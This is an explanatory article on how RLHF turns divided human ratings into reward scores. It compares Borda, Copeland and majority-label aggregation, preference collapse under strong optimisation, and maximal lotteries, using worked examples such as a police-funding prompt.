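# Whether aggregated human ratings of AI responses select divisive responses or broadly acceptable ones

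## How human ratings become a choice between responses

Developers of AI chatbots use people's judgments of the chatbots' responses to change how the chatbots respond, usually through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Raters judge responses to a set of prompts, the developer trains a second model to predict those judgments as a single score for each response, and the chatbot then learns to write responses that score well. When raters agree on what a good response looks like, the way the developer combines their judgments matters little. On contested questions, raters may split into groups with opposite preferences, and a single score can then match the preferences of one group or of neither. Some researchers have therefore used social choice theory, the mathematical study of combining many people's preferences into one decision, to work out how the standard methods handle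 disagreement.

A user might ask an AI whether cities should shift money from the police to social services. In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) had Americans rate AI responses on this issue and nineteen others. For each prompt, they had a language model write a response from each side and a balanced response, which gave each side a short paragraph and ended with a sentence acknowledging trade-offs and reasonable disagreement. Here, A is the response in favour of the shift, B is the response against it and C is the balanced one. In an example with invented numbers, 100 raters score the three responses from 1 to 5, and 55 of the raters favour the shift.

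| Response | Score from the 55 in favour | Score from the 45 against | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (for the shift) | 5 | 1 | 3.2 |
| B (against it) | 1 | 5 | 2.8 |
| C (compromise) | 4 | 4 | 4.0 |

The compromise has the best average rating, but more than half the raters like A best. Which one the chatbot gives depends on what the developer asks the raters and how it uses their answers.

### Divisive and broadly acceptable responses

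A camp is a group of raters who judge the responses to a contested prompt similarly. Camps can differ from one prompt to the next. Stray and colleagues grouped participants by their answers to a survey question about the issue at hand, because they did not want to place every issue on a single liberal–conservative scale.

A response is divisive if one camp rates it highly and another rates it poorly. It is broadly acceptable if most raters in every camp find it at least acceptable. In the table, A and B are divisive and C is broadly acceptable. A is divisive even though it has majority support, and C is broadly acceptable even though it is nobody's first choice. Broad acceptability also differs from moderation, which is a property of the text rather than of people's reactions to it. For example, Stray and colleagues note that a refusal to answer has no slant but may still win less approval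 than another response.

Under first-choice voting, also called plurality voting, the response that the most raters put first wins, which here is A. A is also the Condorcet winner, meaning that a majority prefers it to each other response in a one-to-one comparison, because the 55 raters prefer it to both B and C. C has a higher average score than A, 4.0 to 3.2. Approval is the share of raters who find a response acceptable. If a rating of 4 counts as acceptable, all 100 raters approve of C and 55 approve of A.

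Averaging ratings does not by itself favour the broadly acceptable response. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) compares a response worth 2 to everyone with a response worth 3 to half the raters and 1 to the other half. Both average 2, but multiplying the values instead of adding them would favour the response worth 2 to everyone.

The choice of rule can change the winner even when everyone's rankings stay the same. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with 23 voters and three options in which each option wins under a different one of three well-known rules. Borda count awards two points for a first place and one for a second. Instant runoff removes the option with the fewest first places and passes those votes to each voter's next choice.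 Ranked pairs compares the options two at a time and, where the majority preferences run in a circle, drops the narrowest majority. The margins are thin (the Borda totals are 25, 24 and 20), so the example doesn't show that the choice of rule usually changes the winner.

### What developers ask raters

Conitzer and colleagues mention several forms feedback could take, including approval votes, full or partial rankings, numerical ranges and free text. The two forms that matter most here are ratings and comparisons. In a rating, the rater scores a single response on a scale, often from 1 to 5. In a comparison, the rater sees two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one, sometimes noting how much better it is. According to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), it is common practice to train on relative judgments and keep ratings as supplementary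 information. Training usually discards the strength of preference too. Anthropic's early work had raters place their preference on an eight-step scale, then reduced each answer to a win or loss for training. In the police example, a comparison of A with C would come out 55 to 45, and that count would not reflect that the first camp also thinks well of C.

*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) includes both ratings and comparisons of the same responses. Annotators scored two responses to each prompt on five-point scales, for helpfulness and four other qualities, and then said which was better and by how much, with no option for a tie. The ratings and comparisons mostly agreed, with a correlation of 0.90 between the stated preference and the difference in helpfulness scores. But when two responses had the same helpfulness score, annotators still showed a consistent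 preference for one of them in 45.5% of cases.

The researchers' handling of disagreement matters more for contested prompts. Most tasks had three to five annotators. For each task, the researchers averaged the three most similar preferences, and they discarded the task if even those three lay more than two steps apart, which removed 10% of tasks. They also dropped tasks whose average rounded to zero, which were 22% of the samples. They did this to remove noise, and measured agreement between annotators rose from 0.49 to 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement. Removing noise is sensible for judgments of helpfulness, but this method treats a divided panel the same as a careless one. Suppose three of five annotators find the first response much better and the other two find the second much better. The three most similar preferences are then identical, so the task is kept and recorded as a unanimous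 strong preference for the first response. According to Halpern and colleagues, many prominent deployments take the majority's choice on each pair before training, which also discards the minority's preferences.

Human raters now share this work with AI judges. Lambert estimates that in 2026 a human comparison costs about a dollar or more and an AI judgment costs less than a cent. He reports, however, that AI feedback has not completely replaced human data.

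### From judgments to a score

The developer next fits a reward model, which is trained on human judgments to give each response a single score. It is usually a language model with a small extra layer that outputs the score. Each rater sees only a small sample of responses, but the reward model must be able to score any response, including those no rater has seen. Dai and Fleisig (2024), in *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*, point to this as a main difference from an election, in which voters choose among a fixed list of candidates.

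The Bradley–Terry model is the usual formula for fitting scores to comparisons. In words, the chance that one response beats another rises with the gap between their scores. In symbols, for a prompt $x$ and two responses $y$ and $y'$ with scores $r(x,y)$ and $r(x,y')$:

$$P(y \succ y' \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y)}}{e^{r(x,y)} + e^{r(x,y')}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,y) - r(x,y'))}}$$

If two responses have equal scores, the reward model gives each a 50% chance of being chosen. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring response a 73% chance, and a gap of 3 gives it 95%. Adding the same amount to every score doesn't change these probabilities, because they depend only on the gap. Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. It does this by minimizing a penalty of $-\log P$ for each comparison, where $P$ is the probability the reward model gave to the rater's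 choice. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a report on a family of models from NVIDIA, describes using this method to train a reward model that started as a 72-billion-parameter language model.

With only A and C in the data and 55 of 100 raters choosing A, the best-fitting gap is $\ln(55/45)$, or about 0.20 in A's favour. Once B joins them, three scores have to fit three sets of comparisons at the same time, and it is less obvious which response will come out on top. (Under ideal conditions the order follows the Borda score, the average share of raters who prefer a response to another drawn from the candidate pool, which is the set of responses to one prompt that raters compare or score.)

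The formula gives each response one score, the same for every rater. Halpern and colleagues point out that this assumes raters are interchangeable and their conflicts are noise around a shared standard. Theoretical work on disagreement often gives each rater separate scores instead, and multiplies the gap between a rater's scores for the two responses by a number $\eta$, the comparison sharpness. The higher $\eta$ is, the more reliably raters pick the response they prefer.

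A reward model trained on ratings, by contrast, learns to predict the rating itself, and the penalty is the squared error. If the raters of one response disagree, the average of their ratings gives the smallest penalty, so the model learns to predict that average. Wang and colleagues trained both kinds of reward model on their matched data and tested them on RewardBench, a set of nearly 3,000 pairs in which one response counts as the better. The basic Bradley–Terry version scored 91.5, the version trained on helpfulness ratings 93.0 and a combination of the two methods 94.1. *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (2025) extended the comparison to a pool of base models and found that the rating-trained versions did better by a large margin. However, tests like RewardBench assume that every pair has a right answer, so a high score doesn't show how a reward model treats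 groups of raters who disagree.

### From a score to a response

One use of the scores is to change the language model. The model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely, with a penalty for moving away from the model's starting behaviour. The penalty is there because the score is only a stand-in for what people want, and a model that chases it without limit can end up with responses that score well and are bad. In the notation of Halpern and colleagues, the training objective for a prompt $x$ is

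$$\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{start}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

and the developer averages it over all prompts. Here $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the trained model gives response $y$, $\pi_{\text{start}}$ is the same for the starting model, and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart the two sets of probabilities lie. The number $\beta$ is the optimisation strength: the larger it is, the weaker the penalty and the harder the push towards high scores. Lambert writes $\beta$ where this formula has $1/\beta$, so in his book a larger $\beta$ means a weaker push.

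If training reaches the exact optimum, the result has a simple form:

$$\pi^{*}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{start}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\beta r(x,y)}$$

Each response's final probability is proportional to its starting probability times a factor that grows with its score. If the starting model gives A 10% of the time and C 90%, the gap of 0.20 between their scores raises A to only 12% with $\beta = 1$, but to 45% with $\beta = 10$ and 86% with $\beta = 20$. The same 55–45 split among raters can therefore barely affect the model's behaviour or dominate it, depending on $\beta$. The response with the highest score gains the most relative to its starting probability, but it may not be the one the model gives most often.

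The scores can also be used to pick one response from several without changing the language model. In best-of-N sampling, the model writes N responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user sees the one with the highest score. Any gap in scores is enough to decide the choice, so if A scores 0.20 more than C and both are among the candidates, the user never sees C. Rejection sampling also selects responses by score, commonly from 10 to 30 or more per prompt, and then trains the language model on the highest-scoring ones.

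Conitzer and colleagues propose replacing the single score with a simulated vote. A model would predict how each member of a representative sample of people would rate each candidate response, and a voting rule would pick the winner from those predictions. The developer would have to choose the rule openly, whereas in the standard pipeline the rule is a by-product of the fitting formula.

### The answers in dispute

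Researchers disagree about which response wins when raters divide into camps. Some say the broadly acceptable response wins, which moves the chatbot towards C. Others say the larger camp's favourite wins, so 55 raters out of 100 are enough for A. A minority with strong feelings could also make B win, even though most raters would prefer another response. More than one of these accounts could be right, because a developer who averages scores and a developer who fits a model to comparisons may get different winners from the same raters.

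## The view that comparison training favours broadly acceptable responses

The argument that comparison training favours broadly acceptable responses starts from a theorem about the Bradley–Terry model. Under certain conditions, a reward model fitted to comparisons ranks responses by their Borda scores. A response's Borda score averages its results against the other candidates, so a response can score well if every rater ranks it fairly high, even if few rank it first.

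Researchers disagree about whether that is a good way to choose, but they do not dispute the theorem. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) proposes replacing the standard method, and its first objection is that the method implements Borda. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026), a review of machine-learning systems that combine people's preferences, treats the link between the standard method and Borda as established.

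### An example with three camps

Suppose the raters of three responses divide into three camps:

| Share of raters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | A | C | B |
| 35% | B | C | A |
| 25% | C | A | B |

If only first choices count, A wins with 40%. A also wins a runoff. C is eliminated because it has the fewest first choices, and its supporters prefer A to B, so A beats B by 65% to 35%.

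Under comparisons, the winner is C instead. C beats A by 60% to 40%, because the second and third camps both prefer it, and beats B by 65% to 35%. Its Borda score is the average of 60% and 65%, or 62.5%. A gets 40% against C and 65% against B, for a score of 52.5%. B gets 35% against each of the others, so its score is 35%.

The Borda count by points gives the same order, with 125 points for C, 105 for A and 70 for B for every 100 raters. *An axiomatic characterization of the Borda mean rule* explains that the two ways of calculating Borda scores always produce the same winners when voters rank all the options without ties.

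In *Borda's Rule and Arrow's Independence Condition* (2024), the economist Eric Maskin uses the same three shares in an invented version of the 2016 Republican primaries, with Donald Trump as A, Marco Rubio as B and John Kasich as C. Trump beats Rubio in a runoff that Kasich doesn't reach, although most voters prefer Kasich to either of them.

A Bradley–Terry model fitted to these shares scores C 0.28 above A and 0.76 above B. If the starting model gives each response a third of the time, training with an optimisation strength of 10 makes it give C 94% of the time.

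The example is an easy case for the compromise, because C is also the Condorcet winner, so any rule that follows majorities in one-to-one comparisons would choose it. The example shows that using comparisons can select a compromise that counting only first choices would not, but it doesn't show that Borda would choose a compromise over a response that most raters prefer to it.

### Why the scores follow the Borda order

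The theorem has three conditions. First, the developer has unlimited comparisons, and so knows exactly what share of raters prefers each response in every pair. Second, the reward model can give each response any score without affecting the others' scores. Third, the developer draws the pairs in a fixed way, for instance by picking both responses at random from the pool.

The scores will follow the Borda order even if raters do not behave as the Bradley–Terry formula assumes, for example because they belong to camps with opposite preferences.

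The proof is short. Take a pair of responses $y$ and $z$, and let $P(y \succ z)$ be the share of raters who prefer $y$. The reward model predicts a share of $\sigma(r(y) - r(z))$, where $\sigma(d) = 1/(1+e^{-d})$ is the Bradley–Terry formula from before. The average penalty for this pair is

$$-P(y \succ z)\log \sigma(r(y)-r(z)) \;-\; \big(1-P(y \succ z)\big)\log\big(1-\sigma(r(y)-r(z))\big)$$

If the score of $y$ rises slightly, the penalty changes at a rate of $\sigma(r(y)-r(z)) - P(y \succ z)$, which is the predicted share minus the true share. At the best fit, no small change in the score of $y$ can lower the total penalty. The differences between predicted and true shares must therefore cancel out over all the pairs that include $y$. When every pair is equally common, this means

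$$\sum_{z \neq y} \sigma(r(y)-r(z)) \;=\; \sum_{z \neq y} P(y \succ z)$$

The right-hand side is the Borda score of $y$ multiplied by the number of other responses. So the reward model's predictions can be wrong for individual pairs, but their average for each response is correct. In the three-camp example, the model predicts that 57% of raters prefer C to A and 68% prefer C to B. The true figures are 60% and 65%, and both sets of figures average 62.5%.

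To show that a higher average means a higher score, we add one half to each side of the equation, as if $y$ had tied with itself. The left-hand side becomes $F(r(y))$, where $F(t) = \sum_z \sigma(t - r(z))$ and the sum covers every response in the pool. $F$ is the same function for all responses and strictly increases with $t$, so one response has a higher Borda score than another exactly when it has a higher fitted score.

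Halpern and colleagues prove a more general version, in which some responses can appear in comparisons more often than others. The Borda score then becomes an average that gives more weight to the more frequent responses.

Halpern and colleagues trace the averaging equation to a 1929 paper on tournaments by the mathematician Ernst Zermelo. Bradley and Terry rediscovered it in 1952, as did several others later, but all of these authors assumed that the comparisons followed the formula. Halpern and colleagues say the closest earlier statement of the theorem in its present form is in *Relationships between Borda voting and Zermelo ranking*, by Anderson, Dandurova and colleagues (2009).

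Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, restated the theorem for language models. They focused on what they call hidden context, which is anything that affects a rater's choice but is not available to the reward model, such as the rater's identity. They also addressed a case the simple proof does not cover. If every rater prefers one response to all the others, the best-fitting score for that response is infinite, so there is no exact solution. Adding a small penalty for large scores solves this, and the scores still follow the Borda order.

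The same paper shows that Borda is the only voting rule awarding points by rank that a developer can calculate from pairwise shares alone. Any other scale of points, such as three for first place and one for second, requires raters' full rankings.

### Where real training departs from the theorem

No developer meets the theorem's conditions exactly. Comparisons are sparse, and a reward model scores all responses with one set of parameters, so changing the score of one response changes others.

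Suppose a reward model scores responses only by length. Every rater prefers a 500-word response to both a 90-word and a 100-word one, and prefers the 90-word response to the 100-word one. The model fits these preferences best by giving longer responses higher scores, so it ranks the 100-word response above the 90-word one, contrary to every rater's preference. A response that all raters prefer to another always has the higher Borda score, so the model's ranking differs from the Borda ranking and the theorem does not hold here.

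Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that any reward model that adds up fixed features of a response can fail in this way, and they report that other researchers have extended the proof to richer models. These proofs show that such failures can happen, but not how often. A reward model built on a large language model can use much more information than a response's length, so the example probably exaggerates the problem.

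The theorem also no longer describes the result when the developer keeps only the majority's choice on each pair, as happens in many deployments. Halpern and colleagues explain that the scores then follow the Copeland rule, which ranks responses by how many others they beat in head-to-head majority votes. In the three-camp example, C still comes first because it beats both other responses. But a response that narrowly beat every other would also come first, however much the minority disliked it.

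### Why contested responses score lower

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the theorem on simulated data in which the options were numbers between 0 and 1. An option below 0.8 was worth its own number to everyone. An option of 0.8 or above was worth either double its number or nothing, with equal chance. This chance can represent a split between raters, where half love these options and the other half find them worthless.

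Each option's average utility equals its number, so a ranking by average utility puts the contested option 1.0 first. The researchers fitted a reward model to simulated comparisons, and its scores closely followed the Borda scores rather than average utility.

If a tie counts as half a win, option 1.0 has a Borda score of 0.55. The raters who love it prefer it to everything else, so it scores 1.0 with them. The other raters prefer every option below 0.8 to it and rank it equal to the remaining contested options, which make up a fifth of the pool, so it scores 0.1 with them. The uncontested option 0.45 also scores 0.55, because it beats all the uncontested options below it, which are 45% of the pool, and beats the contested fifth half the time. The highest Borda scores, almost 0.90, go to the uncontested options just below 0.8.

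Option 1.0 does so badly because Borda uses only ranks. Its average value is higher than that of an option just below 0.8, because the admirers gain 1.2 (they value it at 2 instead of 0.8) and the other raters lose 0.8. But its average rank is much lower, because the admirers move it only from the 80th percentile of the pool to the top, while the other raters move it from the top to the 10th percentile.

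Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a response's Borda score is its average percentile in the raters' own rankings of the pool. A response can't rise above first place, so a rater who loves it adds no more to its score than a rater who finds it slightly better than the rest. Strong dislikes also count for less, because a response can't fall below last place. If a rater's values for the responses have a roughly bell-shaped distribution, the same difference in value changes a response's rank more in the middle of the range than at the extremes.

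The simulation tests the mathematics on artificial options, so it is not evidence about how people rate chatbots. A smaller example from the same paper illustrates the point with something closer to a real choice between responses. The labels here are added for clarity, and the Borda scores exclude comparisons of a response with itself.

| Response | Value to 60% of raters | Value to 30% | Value to 10% | Average value | Borda score |
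|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divisive | 10 | 0 | 0 | 6.0 | 60% |
| Broadly liked | 3 | 3 | 1 | 2.8 | 65% |
| Plain | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2.0 | 25% |

Sixty percent of raters prefer the divisive response to each of the others, and its average value is more than twice that of its nearest rival. The broadly liked response still has the best Borda score, because 90% of raters prefer it to the plain one. This example supports the view better than the three-camp example does, since the broadly acceptable response wins under Borda even though the divisive one has both majority support and the highest average value. The result depends on the plain response being in the pool, and in other cases weak candidates and near-duplicates can also change the winner.

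Siththaranjan and colleagues show that Borda and the average rank responses in the same order if the gap between a rater's value for a response and the average value is random, independent from one response to the next, and equally spread for all responses. A contested response ranks lower under Borda than under the average only when it competes with less contested ones.

### The case for ranking by Borda score

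Halpern and colleagues say Borda is appealing because it picks the consensus or compromise response, which no group of annotators strongly objects to, over one backed by a narrower majority, and ranks polarising responses lower. They cite Maskin's paper and Benjamin Reilly's 2002 study of the Borda count in Pacific island countries in support. They offer this as an intuition about how Borda behaves, but the theorem does not guarantee that the winner will be free of strong objections.

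Maskin's main argument is about strength of preference. It begins with Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem, which shows that no method of turning individual rankings of three or more options into a collective ranking can satisfy four conditions that each look reasonable. One condition, the independence of irrelevant alternatives, requires the group's order of two options to depend only on how each person orders those two. The usual reason for this condition is to stop a third candidate from splitting the vote. Maskin thinks it is too strict because it also excludes evidence of how strongly people prefer one option to another.

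In one of his examples, 45% of voters rank x first, z second and y third, and the other 55% rank y first, x second and z third. A majority prefers y to x, but x has the higher Borda score, 72.5% to 55%. If the 45% move z to last place, y wins by 77.5% to 72.5%, even though nobody has changed their mind about x and y.

Arrow's condition forbids such a switch, but Maskin defends it. He argues that voters who rank z between x and y probably see a bigger difference between x and y than voters who rank them next to each other. He proves that this inference is correct on average for an observer who has no prior reason to treat the three options differently.

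He therefore proposes a weaker condition. The group's order of x and y may also depend on how many other options each person ranks between them, but on nothing else about those options. Borda is the only rule that satisfies this condition, a technical requirement of continuity, and five other conditions that nearly all common voting rules satisfy. Those five include treating all voters equally, treating all options equally and responding when an option gains support.

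Borda takes more account of strength of preference than a majority vote does, but less than an average of ratings does. The finding that Borda gives extreme preferences less weight is relative to an average of ratings, so it is consistent with Borda giving them more weight than a majority vote does.

Maura-Rivero and colleagues use nearly the same example as Maskin to reach the opposite conclusion. Two people rank red first, green second and blue third, and three people rank blue first, red second and green third. The Borda totals are 7 for red, 6 for blue and 2 for green. Red is everybody's first or second choice, so a supporter of Borda would call it broadly acceptable. Maura-Rivero and colleagues call the result counterintuitive and argue that a model should return blue, the first choice of three of the five people. They also object that red wins only because green is an option, since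 blue would beat red by three to two if they were the only choices.

They disagree with Maskin about whether green's position is evidence of how strongly people feel about the other options. If the two people who prefer red put green above blue because they strongly dislike blue, then red's victory reflects that dislike, which a majority vote would not capture. But if green is in the pool by chance, its position is weaker evidence of their preferences. Maskin's inference seems safer for elections, where the candidates are usually serious contenders, than for chatbot responses, where the pool contains whatever a language model happened to generate.

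Maskin opposes asking raters how strongly they feel, though doing so could spare a developer the guesswork. An observer can check whether someone really prefers x to y by offering the choice and seeing what the person takes, but Maskin knows of no similar test for strength of preference. He adds that people have a reason to exaggerate on a scale even when there are only two options, whereas they have no reason to lie in a plain vote between the two.

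With three or more options, people can gain by misreporting under Borda too, as Siththaranjan and colleagues point out. In the three-camp example, suppose that three-quarters of A's supporters, or 30% of all raters, choose B whenever they see B and C together, even though they prefer C. C's Borda score drops from 62.5% to 47.5%, B's rises to 50%, and A wins with 52.5%. If all of A's supporters do this, however, B, their last choice, wins with 55%. Paid annotators who see a few random pairs would find this hard to coordinate, but organised users of a public feedback button might manage it.

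### The objection that Borda rewards blandness

A response that many people find acceptable may also be dull. According to Halpern and colleagues, the classic criticism of Borda is that it can systematically favour bland options over distinctive ones that attract both strong support and strong opposition. They attribute this criticism to Michel Balinski and Rida Laraki, whose book *Majority Judgment* (2010) proposes a rule that uses voters' grades instead of their rankings.

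In the table comparing the divisive and the broadly liked response, choosing the broadly liked one lowers the average value from 6.0 to 2.8. The 60% of raters who value the divisive response at 10 instead get one they value at 3. This seems a poor choice for a poem or a joke, since raters who dislike a divisive one lose little. Training with a high optimisation strength can also make the loss close to permanent, because the model almost never gives the divisive response, even to users who would have loved it.

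One reply is that giving strong preferences more weight can be worse. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences "could be quite dangerous". On a question such as police funding, the distinctive responses take a side, and the strong opposition to them is a reason for caution. But Siththaranjan and colleagues think that giving strong preferences less weight can also do harm. In their invented example, a chatbot advises high school students on applying to college, and most of its users come from high-income families. These users would slightly rather not read about Pell Grants, a form of aid for low-income students. Because comparison training follows the Borda count, it teaches the chatbot to mention the grants less, although low-income students need to know about them to work out whether they can afford college.

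Borda also gives a response credit only when raters prefer it to another response, so inoffensiveness alone does not earn a high score. A response that every rater places in the middle of the pool scores 50%. One that every rater ranks second in a pool of ten scores 89%, but every rater prefers it to eight of the other nine, so it is hardly mediocre. If some raters put a divisive response first and the rest put it last, its score is the share who put it first. It therefore beats the middling response when more than half the raters put it first. In the police example, where no rater puts C first, A has a Borda score of 55% and C has 50%.

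## The view that the larger camp's favourite wins

Other researchers expect the larger camp's preference to win. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) gives an example in which 60% of annotators prefer direct responses and 40% prefer nuanced caveats. A model trained on their averaged preferences will give direct responses, which will suit the smaller group poorly.

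That example has only two kinds of response, so no compromise could win. Adding a compromise doesn't necessarily help. Suppose the raters of A, B and C divide into two camps:

| Share of raters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | A | C | B |
| 40% | B | C | A |

A beats each of the others by 60% to 40%, so its Borda score is 60%. C loses to A by 60% to 40% and beats B by 60% to 40%, so its score is 50%. B's score is 40%.

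As in the police example, the compromise, C, loses whenever one camp has more than half the raters, even if everyone thinks well of C and the smaller camp detests A.

This result depends on nobody ranking C first. Suppose instead that 55% rank A over C over B, 20% rank B over C over A, and 25% rank C first and split evenly between A and B for second. C's Borda score is then 62.5% and A's is 61.25%, so C wins even though a majority ranks A first.

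### How training enlarges the lead

A Bradley–Terry model fitted to the two-camp example scores A at about 0.27, C at 0 and B at −0.27. If the starting model gives each response a third of the time, training to the exact optimum has these results:

| Optimisation strength (β) | A | C | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42.7% | 32.5% | 24.8% |
| 5 | 75.6% | 19.4% | 5.0% |
| 10 | 93.4% | 6.2% | 0.4% |

At β = 1, the chatbot still gives all three responses fairly often. At β = 10, it gives the smaller camp's favourite less than once in 200 responses, although 40% of raters like it best.

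Real training often optimizes at least this strongly. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) reports that developers typically use penalties equivalent to a β between 10 and 100. (The paper's β is the size of the penalty, so it gives the range as 0.01 to 0.1.) It proves that if a share $p$ of raters prefers one of two responses, that response's final probability is proportional to its starting probability times $p^{\beta}$. With equal starting probabilities and β = 10, a split of 80% to 20% among raters becomes 99.9999% to 0.0001% in the model's output. A split of 51% to 49% becomes 60% to 40% at β = 10 and 98% to 2% at β = 100.

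### Preference collapse

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, use the term "preference collapse" for the extreme case, in which the trained model virtually disregards the minority's preferences. They start with a 51–49 split between two responses. Without a penalty for moving away from the starting model, the model learns to give the majority's choice every time, because any lead in the score is enough.

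The penalty prevents this but biases the trained model towards the responses the starting model already gave most often. Suppose 60% of raters prefer A. At β = 1, the trained model gives A 60% of the time only if the starting model gives both responses equally often. If the starting model gives A 90% of the time, the trained model gives it 93% of the time, and if the starting model gives A 10% of the time, the trained model gives it 14% of the time. A strongly skewed starting model can therefore outweigh the majority's preference as well as the minority's.

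To find out how skewed starting models are, Xiao and colleagues drew pairs of responses from two small language models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B. In most pairs, the model was far more likely to write one response than the other, while the reward model's preferences were more even. They suggest that length may explain this, because each added word makes a response less probable. If so, the finding is little evidence of a skew between viewpoints. Any exact wording of a long argument for moving money from the police is very improbable, but a model can make the same argument in thousands of other ways.

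Preference collapse favours whichever response has the highest score, which isn't always the larger camp's favourite. In the three-camp example, training pushed the model to give the compromise 94% of the time. When there are only two responses, as in most discussions of collapse, the majority's choice always scores highest.

Both groups of researchers propose rewarding the model for variety. Xiao and colleagues replace the usual penalty with a bonus for entropy, a measure of how evenly the model spreads its probability over different responses. Each response's final probability is then proportional to $e^{r(x,y)}$ and doesn't depend on the starting model. In the two-camp example, this gives the percentages in the table for β = 1. A pure entropy bonus would also reward gibberish, so in practice they apply it only to responses that the starting model is reasonably likely to write.

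They measured how far the trained model's preferences between paired responses differed from the reward model's. Their method reduced this gap from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT-1.3B, where zero is a perfect match. The test used a general dataset of helpful and harmless responses and compared the language model with the reward model rather than with people. The results therefore show that the language model can match the reward model's proportions more closely, but not that those proportions reflect the actual sizes of the camps.

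Slocum and colleagues keep the pull towards the starting model and add a separate control for variety. One setting makes the output proportional to raters' preferences, apart from the starting model's influence. They got the best results between that setting and standard training, because quality fell when they pushed variety too far. They suggest noise as one explanation. Raters disagreed on 37% of comparisons in their dataset, and researchers think much of that disagreement was random. Exaggerating the majority's preference can remove such noise, but it also removes real disagreement between camps.

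### Majority labels and Copeland's rule

Developers who keep only the majority's choice on each pair discard the size of the majority before training begins. A response's recorded share of the votes on each pair is then either 0 or 1, and these shares add up to its number of majority wins, so the scores follow Copeland's rule instead of Borda's.

In the two-camp example, A wins two contests, C wins one and B wins none, so the order is the same as under Borda. But majority labels change the winner in the earlier example with a divisive, a broadly liked and a plain response. The broadly liked response won under Borda, but the divisive one beats each of the others by 60% to 40%, so it comes first under Copeland's rule. The raters and their preferences are the same under both rules, and the developer has only changed how the votes are recorded.

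Majorities of 51% and 99% also produce the same label, so the fitted scores of two responses no longer get closer when raters are almost evenly divided. If the labels form a consistent ranking, the fit keeps improving as the gaps between scores grow, and only early stopping or a penalty on large scores keeps them finite. The reinforcement learning that follows can therefore make a model almost certain to give the response that a very narrow majority prefers.

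Three of the researchers who studied preference collapse nevertheless recommend majority labels. In *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) ask why RLHF works so well in practice if it follows Borda, which can pass over a Condorcet winner. They attribute this to developers usually paying for only one judgment of each pair, which makes every recorded share 0 or 1, just as with majority labels. They prove that a response that wins all its recorded comparisons gets the highest score, and that if the recorded comparisons form a consistent ranking, the scores reproduce it.

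However, the theorem refers to the majority of recorded judgments, which may differ from the majority of people if only one rater judges each pair. Suppose that, in the two-camp example, a different randomly chosen rater judges each of the three pairs. A wins both its comparisons only 36% of the time, C 24% and B 16%. In the remaining 24%, the judgments form a cycle in which each response wins once. If one randomly chosen rater judges all three pairs, A wins 60% of the time, B wins 40% and C never wins.

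A real reward model learns from many similar prompts at once, so its scores probably reflect the wider population more, and fall closer to the Borda order, than this single-prompt calculation suggests. Xiao and colleagues themselves call the agreement with majority preferences largely incidental, because it comes from the cost of hiring several raters per pair.

For developers who can afford more raters, they recommend taking the majority label for each pair. They prove that the fitted scores then always put a Condorcet winner first, and never rank a response below one that every rater likes less. The guarantee about Condorcet winners prevents a compromise from beating the majority's favourite, but a developer looking for broadly acceptable responses might want the compromise to win. The success of RLHF is weak evidence for following majorities on contested prompts, because raters agree on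 many everyday tasks, where most sensible rules would choose the same response.

The same paper recognises that always giving the majority's choice can be unfair. If three people prefer one response and two prefer another, it suggests giving the first 60% of the time and the second 40%. But with more than two responses, there may be no set of probabilities that matches all the comparisons. In the two-camp example, A and C would have to appear in a ratio of 3 to 2, and so would C and B. A and B would then appear in a ratio of 9 to 4, although the raters prefer A to B by only 3 to 2. Xiao and colleagues prove that exact matching is possible only when a Bradley–Terry model fits the shares perfectly.

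### Maximal lotteries and Nash learning

Copeland's rule has no clear winner when the majority preferences form a cycle. A maximal lottery deals with this by choosing a response at random, with probabilities that no other choice can beat on average. Germain Kreweras introduced the idea in 1965 and Peter Fishburn developed it in 1984.

The calculation starts with the margin between each pair of responses, which is the share of raters who prefer the first minus the share who prefer the second:

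$$M(y,z) = P(y \succ z) - P(z \succ y)$$

A lottery gives each response $y$ a probability $p(y)$. It is maximal if its average margin against every response $z$ is zero or more:

$$\sum_y p(y)\,M(y,z) \ge 0$$

In the two-camp example, A beats both B and C by a margin of 0.2. Against any lottery, A's average margin is 0.2 times the chance that the lottery picks B or C. So A beats every lottery that might pick B or C, and the only maximal lottery picks A with certainty. In the three-camp example, C beats both other responses, so the maximal lottery picks C with certainty. The method selects a compromise when majorities prefer it to each alternative, but never picks the compromise in the two-camp example.

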